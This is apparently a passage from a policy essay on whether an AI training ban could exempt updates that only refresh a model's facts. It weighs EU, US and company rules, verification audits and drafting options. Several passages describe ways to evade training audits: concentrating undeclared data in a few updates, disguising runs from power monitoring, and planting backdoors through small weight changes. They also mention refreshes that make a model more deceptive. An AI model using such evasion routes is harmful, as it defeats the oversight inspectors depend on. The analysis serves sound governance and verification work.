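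ControlAI replied that the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI that comes from mathematical optimisation rather than software that people write by hand. It argued that the condition therefore leaves most software untouched and affects only a small part of all AI activity. Another reader answered that the condition would still cover nearly all of today's useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, because an optimisation process found their weights.

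The definition exempts ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet or a hand-written search program. The original objection still holds, though, because the definition does not separate major from minor contributions by a language model.

Whether the condition covers a refresh depends largely on how the developer prepares it. If engineers choose the text and start the run, the language model being trained does none of the improving, so the condition arguably doesn't apply. But developers often use models to prepare training data. The developers of Jupiter-N, for example, trained it partly on text that the unmodified model had written. A trained classifier that picks suitable web pages is also a found system. The critic thought nobody could decide whether such roles are major. It is also unclear whether giving a model newer facts counts as improving it.

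A definition based on capability would settle that last question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI changing its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it "meaningfully more capable", then using the improved version to make further improvements. By this definition, a model that selected news articles and trained itself on them would not be improving itself recursively if its abilities stayed the same, but it would be if the articles also made it better at designing the next round of training. Applying the definition would require testing the model after each round.

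### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models but does not ban further training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), how the Act applies to a modified model depends mainly on who does the training.

However often the original developer trains a model further, the result is legally the same model, even if it has a new name or new skills. The Commission dates a model's life from its first large pretraining run and includes everything the developer, or someone acting for it, does to the model afterwards, before or after release.

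When updating a model, the developer must still keep the technical documentation current and apply its copyright policy to the new text. If the model poses systemic risk as defined by the Act, the developer must also assess the risks continuously, and the Commission suggests more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. These duties are the same for a knowledge refresh and for training aimed at new skills.

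The Act also counts computing over a model's whole life, which MIRI's draft does not. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total has capabilities matching the most advanced models, which puts it in the systemic-risk class. Suppose a developer has used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model with 100 billion active weights and then refreshes it with 40 billion tokens at a time. Each refresh adds 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the 42nd takes the total past the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

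The developer could then argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. The developer has to make the case, and the Commission accepts benchmark results and information about the training data as evidence. The "most advanced" standard rises as other models improve, so a developer whose model had gained only newer facts in the meantime would have a reasonable argument. If the Commission agreed, the developer would have to notify it again after any substantial change in the facts behind the decision. A later refresh that raised the model's skills might be such a change.

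According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider with its own legal duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used for the original model. This threshold never applies to the original developer, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick.

A refresh would rarely come close to the one-third threshold. Llama-3.1-8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and one-third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, more than 800 times what Öncel and colleagues used to refresh it. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is instead one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for the rest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model with 100 billion active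 weights, the higher threshold allows about 5.6 trillion tokens, 33 times as many as MIRI's ban on post-training would.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, another law firm's summary, explains that a modifier becomes a provider when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third computing figure is only an indicator of such a change. In principle, a large refresh that added only facts should not count, while a small one that added a dangerous ability should. In practice, companies will probably rely on the indicator because it is much easier to check. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

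A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model carries systemic risk, though, the modifier must meet all the duties for that class, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

For finished products, the AI Act also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. Makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring, must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after its release don't count as substantial modifications if the maker determined the changes and their effects on performance at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

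The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without applying again. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application.

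For example, suppose software detects strokes in brain scans, and its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The maker could commit to retraining the software on images from the new machines, name the test set and state the lowest accuracy it will accept. The maker can release the retrained software if it passes; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

This comes closer than any of the computing limits to regulating the refresh itself, because the regulator sees the data, the method and the required result before the update. It works partly because such a device has a narrow intended use, so a few measurements cover most of what matters. A general language model has no comparably narrow set of uses.

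### Substantial changes and re-testing

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so successive refreshes add up here too. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model above this threshold or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

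The statute does not define "substantially modified". A large developer could argue that adding a few months of news is not a substantial change, even though it might alter nearly every answer about current events. That argument would be much harder to make for a refresh that also improved coding, as in Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Developers decide first where the line falls, and the state's attorney general and the courts decide if anyone disputes it.

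AI companies have also set their own conditions for retesting a model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One condition was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods. The other was six calendar months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

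A single refresh would not meet the first kind of condition. Öncel and colleagues added 0.04% to the training of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas a fourfold increase would mean adding 300%. The time limit is more useful for rolling refreshes because it eventually prompts a test, however small the updates are and whether or not anyone notices a change in ability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered incremental updates if they brought unexpected, significant increases in capability. This comes nearest to judging a refresh by its result, but OpenAI has to run at least some tests on every update to discover an unexpected increase. All three companies wrote these conditions to detect increases in capability, so a refresh that made a model more willing to deceive without making it more capable would not obviously trigger any of them. The companies also revise their policies often, and outsiders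 cannot hold them to a condition they have dropped.

### Whether a law could permit only some kinds of learning

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers what would happen to such rules under continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself with what it learns from its users. No company had released a general-purpose model that did this when he wrote, although the coding company Cursor was already updating one of its models several times a day.

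He asks whether a law could permit some kinds of change in a model and forbid others. He leaves the question open because the answer depends on technology that does not yet exist. Continual learning might do little more than improve a model's memory of a user's needs, which would raise few concerns. But it might add a dangerous capacity, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or bring back a bias that the developer had removed. His distinction between capacities and propensities resembles the one between skills and behaviour.

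Wilf-Townsend expects learning during use to weaken rules like the AI Act and SB 53, which use the amount of training to decide which models to regulate. A model could become more capable after its developer had measured its training. An audit done before release would no longer describe the model in use, and there could eventually be as many versions as users. If an insurance agent's everyday use gradually taught a tool to discriminate, the agent would have caused the change but been the least able to understand it, and it would be hard to say whether the agent, the company that sold the tool or the original developer should be liable.

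A refresh by the developer avoids several of these problems. The developer chooses the text, trains one new version for everyone and can test it before release, so the same organization knows about the model and controls it. Regulators could examine the data and compare the old version with the new one. Refreshes are therefore easier to regulate under a law that permits only some kinds of learning, though the developer still can't choose what the model learns from the permitted text.

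Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might continuously monitor individual copies of models, with some loss of privacy for users, or regulate how developers allow their models to change. The second approach suits refreshes better because a regulator would need to deal only with the developer, and would not have to monitor what each user's copy had learned.

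## Whether a ban could exempt refreshes only

Suppose a government bans further training of AI models, or bans models from modifying themselves, but still allows training that only brings a model's facts up to date. The case for this exemption depends on four claims:

1. Refreshes have a value that looking facts up cannot supply.
2. A refresh differs measurably from training that adds skills.
3. An outsider can check which of the two a developer has carried out.
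4. A long series of permitted refreshes does not add up to what the ban forbids.

If looking facts up works just as well, nobody needs the exemption. If any of the other claims fails, the exemption becomes a loophole.

### What a refresh adds to looking facts up

Any ban on training would still allow retrieval, because retrieval does not change a model's weights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act.

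Opponents of an exemption can argue that retrieval is enough, and for plain facts the evidence supports them. In Kim and colleagues' test, a model that could consult Wikipedia gave the updated answer about ten times as often as one retrained every month. The refreshes by Öncel and colleagues only modestly improved performance on events after the cutoff.

Supporters reply that a model needs background knowledge to find the right article and understand it. Accuracy on Daily Oracle kept declining even when the model had articles published up to the day before each event. The best retrieval system in Ren and colleagues' comparison still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions that depended on a new fact. But neither result shows that a refresh would have helped, and Öncel and colleagues tested their refreshed models without giving them documents. Testing whether a refresh helps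 would require comparing an old model and a refreshed one that have the same search tool.

Refreshing also matters more the longer a ban lasts, because looking facts up is a much worse substitute over decades than during a short pause. An assistant with a cutoff in 2026 can probably cope with 2028 by reading a few articles per question. ControlAI's plan is meant to last 20 years. By 2046 the same assistant would need articles to explain the background to its other articles, and few of the programming libraries it knows would still be in use.

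*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that a fixed system is not a safer choice, because as the world changes it either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, which carries its own risks. The paper adds that continual learning could help systems adapt to new safety rules. An exemption for facts alone would not cover that benefit, because adapting to new rules is a change in behaviour.

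### Telling a refresh from skill training

The best evidence that a refresh can be distinguished from skill acquisition is the published equivalence test, in which six models' average scores on general tests barely changed. The main evidence against this is that the same text raised Gemma-3-1B's general scores at a learning rate about ten times higher. Supporters of an exemption can argue that a tenfold gap in learning rate is wide enough to base a rule on, but the gap comes from one model, and OLMo2-1B did not follow the same pattern.

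Even a perfect test for new skills would not separate safe updates from dangerous ones, because learning about a new software flaw, for example, can make a model more dangerous without teaching it a new skill. A ban meant to limit harm therefore should not exempt an update just because it adds only facts.

In Creighton's *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (2019), Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed a similar problem with AI systems that redesign themselves. He considered permitting only the kinds of self-improvement that people had judged safe, such as software updates or extra memory, but thought that sorting safe kinds from unsafe ones would be extremely complicated. Preventing even one specific kind of modification, he thought, would require such a deep understanding of self-improvement that reaching it would probably solve the whole problem of making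 self-improvement safe. If he is right, anyone able to draft a sound exemption for refreshes would have little need for the ban.

Kumar was discussing agents whose changes nobody can predict. He distinguished them from ordinary machine learning, where a system gets better at a task but cannot change its own design. A refresh run by a developer is ordinary training, and people can compare the model before and after. This argument is weaker if the model selects its own training text. Vetting also remains difficult, because a comparison reveals only the skills somebody thought to test.

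Kumar also opposed forbidding self-improvement. He thought that permitting only limited forms would sidestep the real problem of how to trust a system to build a more capable one. Supporters of a ban aren't trying to solve that problem, and they can accept his warning about vetting as a reason to forbid self-improvement.

### What an outsider can check

Arms control has faced a similar problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, but AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

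Researchers have made more progress on checking what text a developer used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, asked developers to hand over the training data in order, the code and the checkpoints saved along the way. Their main test relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits to text it has just seen. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they compute

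M(d, W) = (average loss on text kept out of training) − (loss on d)

where the loss is the average −log p. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fade. The team tested this on a model with 124 million weights and 8.8 billion tokens of training text. Checking 1% of the passages was enough to see the pattern, and made-up checkpoints did not produce it. The new tests cost about 1.3% as much as the original training. They also work when a developer trains on one dataset after another, as in a rolling refresh.

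The checks are weakest against text the developer does not declare, because the inspector cannot test a passage without knowing that it exists. When Choi and colleagues secretly added program code equal to 5% of one segment of the run, the overfitting test missed it. But the weights had moved further than usual in that segment, and repeating its training exposed the addition. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape these checks. This is a serious gap for a refresh, because Slocum and colleagues' models typically began to treat a false claim as true after only 1 to 5 million tokens.

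*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) closes much of this gap. Its system records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, and a hash of the data (a short code that changes if the data does). It then reruns a random 1% of the updates to check that the results match. On models with up to 2 billion weights, it slowed training by at most 19%. When text was added, removed or swapped in amounts that earlier work had found sufficient to corrupt a model, the system detected the change almost every time. The practical version assumes that developers cannot tamper with a sealed program running on their own machines.

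In those experiments, the undeclared text was spread evenly through the run, which makes it easier to catch. If an inspector repeats a random share p of updates, the chance of catching at least one of k undeclared updates is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, an inspector would almost certainly catch an addition spread over 1,000 updates but would have only a 10% chance of catching one packed into ten. At Choi and colleagues' batch size of about 490,000 tokens, ten updates hold nearly 5 million tokens, as much text as Slocum needed to implant some claims. The model might learn less from text packed so tightly, and inspectors could repeat more updates, though this would take more compute.

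Auditors can also check the training settings. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) audited training by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which can nearly match full training for a refresh. An auditor restores a checkpoint, repeats selected steps and requires the results to match bit for bit. In a 100-step run on a model with 7 billion weights, a random audit of ten steps caught a false report of how far one update had moved the weights. Separate checks of targeted steps caught a falsely reported loss and a skipped update.

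The team also ran training in which the learning rate was secretly four times higher at five of 200 steps. The developer's own records of loss and weight movement put three of the five among the most suspicious 15% of steps. By sampling those steps more heavily, an auditor would need 19 checks instead of 74 for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step. The records helped little in finding skipped updates. Exact repetition slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, and it requires the auditor to have matching hardware and software.

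*OPEN-1B* (2026) takes exact repetition furthest, letting anyone rerun any step of the model's pretraining on a consumer computer. However, the model's core calculations ran several times slower than usual, and it scores lower on benchmarks than the comparable OLMo2-1B, which was trained on about ten times as much text.

Commercial developers would not want inspectors to copy their data or weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the checks on a secure cluster that cannot communicate with the outside world and stores nothing permanently, so that the inspector sees only hashes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) instead describes cryptographic proofs that every update used the declared data and weights. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties the finished model to an authorised dataset without proving each step.

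These methods show which text and settings a developer used, but not what the model learned from them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". For a refresh, even credible claims about the data would not be enough, because the model could learn a skill from declared web pages. The audit by Xia and colleagues would not cover this case, since it excludes harmful data that a developer has openly declared.

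*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking a result. It lets a developer prove how well a model predicts text chosen by an auditor without revealing the weights or training data. For a model with 13 billion weights, the calculations covered so far took 131 seconds. An inspector could ask for the same proof for both the old and new models. But predicting text well is different from solving problems, and the skills that matter most to a ban would need longer tests.

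Inspectors would also have to find undeclared runs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for training in the electricity a data centre draws, which rises and falls roughly once per second during a run. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best strategy they found for hiding a run escaped detection over a full day in at most 13% of cases. In small-scale training, that strategy required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same loss.

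A power meter can detect training but not what text the model is training on. If the law forbade all training at a site, the rhythm of the power draw alone would be grounds for an inspection. With an exemption, the operator could claim to be running a refresh, and the inspector would have to check the data and the result. The simulated data centre's normal background load also included eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, so a modest refresh could go unnoticed.

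In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against determined cheating. The proposal covers thousands of chips running for months, whereas Öncel and colleagues ran each refresh on one machine with eight chips.

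Physical inspections are more practical today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but it cites a judgement that the highest levels of audit, with short-notice visits and continuous monitoring for deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### How permitted refreshes add up

Suppose a rule lets each refresh raise a model's average test score by up to 0.01 over the previous version. A developer that refreshes monthly could gain up to 0.12 in a year without breaking the rule. If the rule instead compares every version with the original model, the total gain cannot exceed 0.01.

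Small monthly changes may not be random, so they could add up in one direction instead of largely cancelling out. Öncel and colleagues reported the best of several learning rates for each model. A developer that did the same every month could keep whichever version had gained the most within the margin.

For AI systems that keep changing, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing neighbouring versions to support a claim that each new version is as safe as the one before. Every such claim could be accurate within its margin of error even if the system had drifted far from the version that regulators first approved. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also warns that continual learning could make a safe model unsafe, through poisoned data or because the model accidentally unlearns its safety training.

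A fixed original becomes a less reliable reference as years pass, because it will do worse on any question that assumes current knowledge. The later model will then appear to have gained skill when it has only gained facts. Tests built on fictitious documents, like those in *MemoReason*, would reduce this effect. Published tests also leak into later web crawls, so inspectors would need to write new questions and give them to both models.

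*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is the loss of certification, because every benchmark report and safety review refers to one particular set of weights. But *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about the parts that stayed the same, though claims about the model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially. Monthly refreshes would require new evidence every month, so an exemption that depends on testing might work better with a yearly schedule.

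### Four ways to draft the exemption

An exemption could define a permitted refresh by its data, its method, its purpose or its measured result. The table applies each definition to three of the hard cases described earlier.

| Rule | New version of a programming library | Software flaw | News reports about AI systems | What it blocks needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: only dated news and reference text | Permits the documentation, blocks other people's programs | Permits | Permits | Older text that protects existing skills |
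| Method: caps on computing, learning rate and weight change | Permits | Permits | Permits | Large refreshes of very large models |
| Purpose: only to update facts | Unclear, since the aim is usually working code | Permits, unless the aim is to attack | Permits | Library updates made to keep code working |
| Measured result: newer facts, same skills and behaviour | Permits if the old model does as well with the documentation | Depends on whether the tests include attacks | Blocks if tests of choice show a change | Harmless refreshes that fail by chance |

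A rule about data is attractive because an inspector can apply it before training starts, using records like those of Liu and Sharma. Ruis and colleagues' findings also support it, since news and encyclopaedias mostly influence factual answers, while code and worked mathematics influence reasoning. But Zheng and colleagues found that narrow news-like text damages other abilities. The rule would therefore have to permit some older text, including mathematics and code, and an inspector would need to confirm that the model had already trained on that text.

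The rule also doesn't address the other two hard cases, because a public catalogue of software flaws is reference text by any ordinary definition and a report about a deceptive AI is dated news. Reading the data more carefully may not help much. Machine-learning researchers who examined Ye and colleagues' datasets did only somewhat better than chance at identifying the behaviour each would induce.

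*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a legal proposal by Hacker and Holweg that sorts changes by method. It treats retrieval, new system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and larger fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as substantial. A tight cap on computing might do little harm to refreshes. Öncel and colleagues found that 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered text updated Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-1B as well as 40 billion tokens of more loosely filtered text. Only OLMo2-1B gained from the larger set, and only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51. After post-training, however, the Llama model refreshed on the larger set showed the bigger gain, so the cap could do more harm than the first comparison suggests.

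A cap on the learning rate would have to differ between models, since the rate that suited Gemma made OLMo2-1B worse. A cap on how far the weights move would be easy to state, but Choi and colleagues note that even small changes to the weights could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A developer might also avoid this cap altogether if the regulator measures movement in the released file. *In-Cell Learning* describes models, stored in a compressed 4-bit form, that keep learning without changing that file. None of these caps depends on the content of the text, so a small refresh on attack techniques would pass as easily as one on election results.

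*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the EU defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance with the law or alters the purpose for which its maker had it assessed. The purpose criterion works reasonably well for a recruitment tool, but a general language model has no single purpose to alter, and the same notice about a software flaw helps both attackers and defenders.

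A developer's tuning records can reveal its purpose. Öncel and colleagues recommend choosing the learning rate by testing on the kind of performance the developer wants. A developer that picks its settings by coding scores is trying to improve coding, whatever it tells the regulator. Still, a rule about purpose cannot catch a skill or behaviour that the developer never intended to add.

Rules about results have precedents in other fields. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that US government agencies should follow extra procedures when an update to an AI system moves its outcomes past a threshold fixed in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the FDA's non-binding guidance on predetermined plans for medical devices recommends recording a change that fails its acceptance criteria and not implementing it. A ban on dangerous models would have to go further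 and require developers to delete a refreshed version that failed, since somebody could otherwise use or steal the weights.

Measuring the result is the only one of the four approaches that can catch all three hard cases, but its success depends on which tests the regulator includes and how it sets the margins.

### Margins and hidden skills

The published equivalence test used a margin of 0.01 on the average of thirteen tasks. Suppose a refresh raises the score on one task by 0.12 and leaves the other twelve unchanged. The average rises by 0.12 / 13, or about 0.009, which is inside the margin. If that task is writing attack programs, the model passes the test despite a large gain in a dangerous skill.

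An equivalence test is somewhat stricter than this, because the whole confidence interval must lie inside the margin. The published interval extended 0.004 on either side of the average. With the same uncertainty, the measured average could rise by at most 0.006 and still pass. One task could then gain nearly 0.08 if the others did not change, or nearly 0.14 if another fell by 0.06, the largest single-task loss that Öncel and colleagues report.

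The problem gets worse if the rule compares each version only with the one before it, because gains add up. A task score that starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.12 a month reaches 0.92 after six monthly refreshes, while the average across tasks never rises by more than 0.01 in any month.

Setting a separate margin for each task solves the averaging problem but creates false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless refresh, and the thirteen tests are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. Larger tests reduce this risk. Suppose a refresh changes 10% of a model's answers, half for the better and half for the worse. The 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy has a half-width of 1.645 × √(0.1/n), where n is the number of questions. With fewer than about 2,700 questions, the interval is too wide for any model to pass with a margin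 of 0.01. With 10,000 questions, a harmless refresh passes about 87% of the time. Thirteen such tests would need 130,000 questions, and many would have to be new each time to avoid leaks.

Testing base models can also miss a skill that appears only after post-training. For example, suppose the old and refreshed base models both score 0.40 on a programming test. After the same post-training, the old one might score 0.55 and the refreshed one 0.65. A regulator who tested only the base models would conclude that the refresh had added no skill.

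There is some evidence that refreshes and post-training interact in this way. Öncel and colleagues post-trained the original and refreshed versions of two models on pairs of better and worse answers. The original versions' scores on the news questions barely changed, while the refreshed OLMo2-7B improved and the refreshed Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. The experiment tested only news knowledge, in two models, so it doesn't show that a reasoning skill can stay hidden. That is plausible, though, because mid-training on mathematics improved Llama models' results after later reinforcement learning.

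A regulator should therefore give the old and refreshed models identical post-training and test the finished assistants. A developer could still use weak post-training for the test and better methods afterwards. To guard against this, the tester could train both models directly on the skill in question, with the same data and the same small budget, and see which learns more. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar method when they tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology. Because this test is itself skill training, a ban would need a second exemption for testers, who would have to keep or destroy the resulting models securely.

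### A narrow exemption or none

The best version of the exemption would combine all four rules, since each covers some of the others' gaps. Before training, the developer would declare the training text and settings and state that the purpose was to update facts. It could use public text from after the cutoff, plus older text that the model had already seen. Inspectors would check the declaration by rerunning randomly chosen training updates. The law would also cap the total computing for all refreshes of a model at a small share of the computing used in its original training.

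A cap of 1%, for example, would allow Llama-3.1-8B about 25 refreshes the size of Öncel and colleagues' smaller one, or three the size of their larger one. The smaller refresh covered 16 months of text, so 25 like it would cover decades. The cap would still rule out anything close to a second pretraining run.

After training, testers would give the refreshed and original models the same post-training, then compare them on each dangerous skill separately and on tests of behaviour such as those in *Alignment Pretraining*. A version that failed would have to be deleted. Supporters can point out that medical regulators already approve retraining in advance on similar terms, and that a total ban would push users towards older, less accurate systems or untested illegal updates. They need to show only that these checks would catch a gain large enough to matter, even if a refresh sometimes teaches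 a skill.

Opponents can grant that each check works reasonably well and still prefer no exemption. An exemption keeps the equipment, staff and software for training in lawful use, so somebody planning a forbidden run would only have to change the training text. It also removes the simplest evidence of a violation, which is that any training is happening. Limits on computing power also weaken over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that better algorithms let developers do more with small amounts of computing power, and that developers can split training across several sites.

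The inspector would also learn about a new skill only after the model had acquired it. If the ban exists to prevent a catastrophe, the harm from one missed skill gain could outweigh all the benefits of fresher facts, most of which retrieval can supply. Kumar's warning is another reason against the exemption, because the test writers would have to know in advance which changes are dangerous.

The harm from an undetected skill gain depends on how close the model already is to the capability level the ban is meant to prevent. For a small model far below that level, missing an improvement of a few points does little harm, and an exemption that requires testing seems worth having. The evidence so far does not support an exemption for models near that level, because the refresh experiments used small models and mostly multiple-choice tests of skill.
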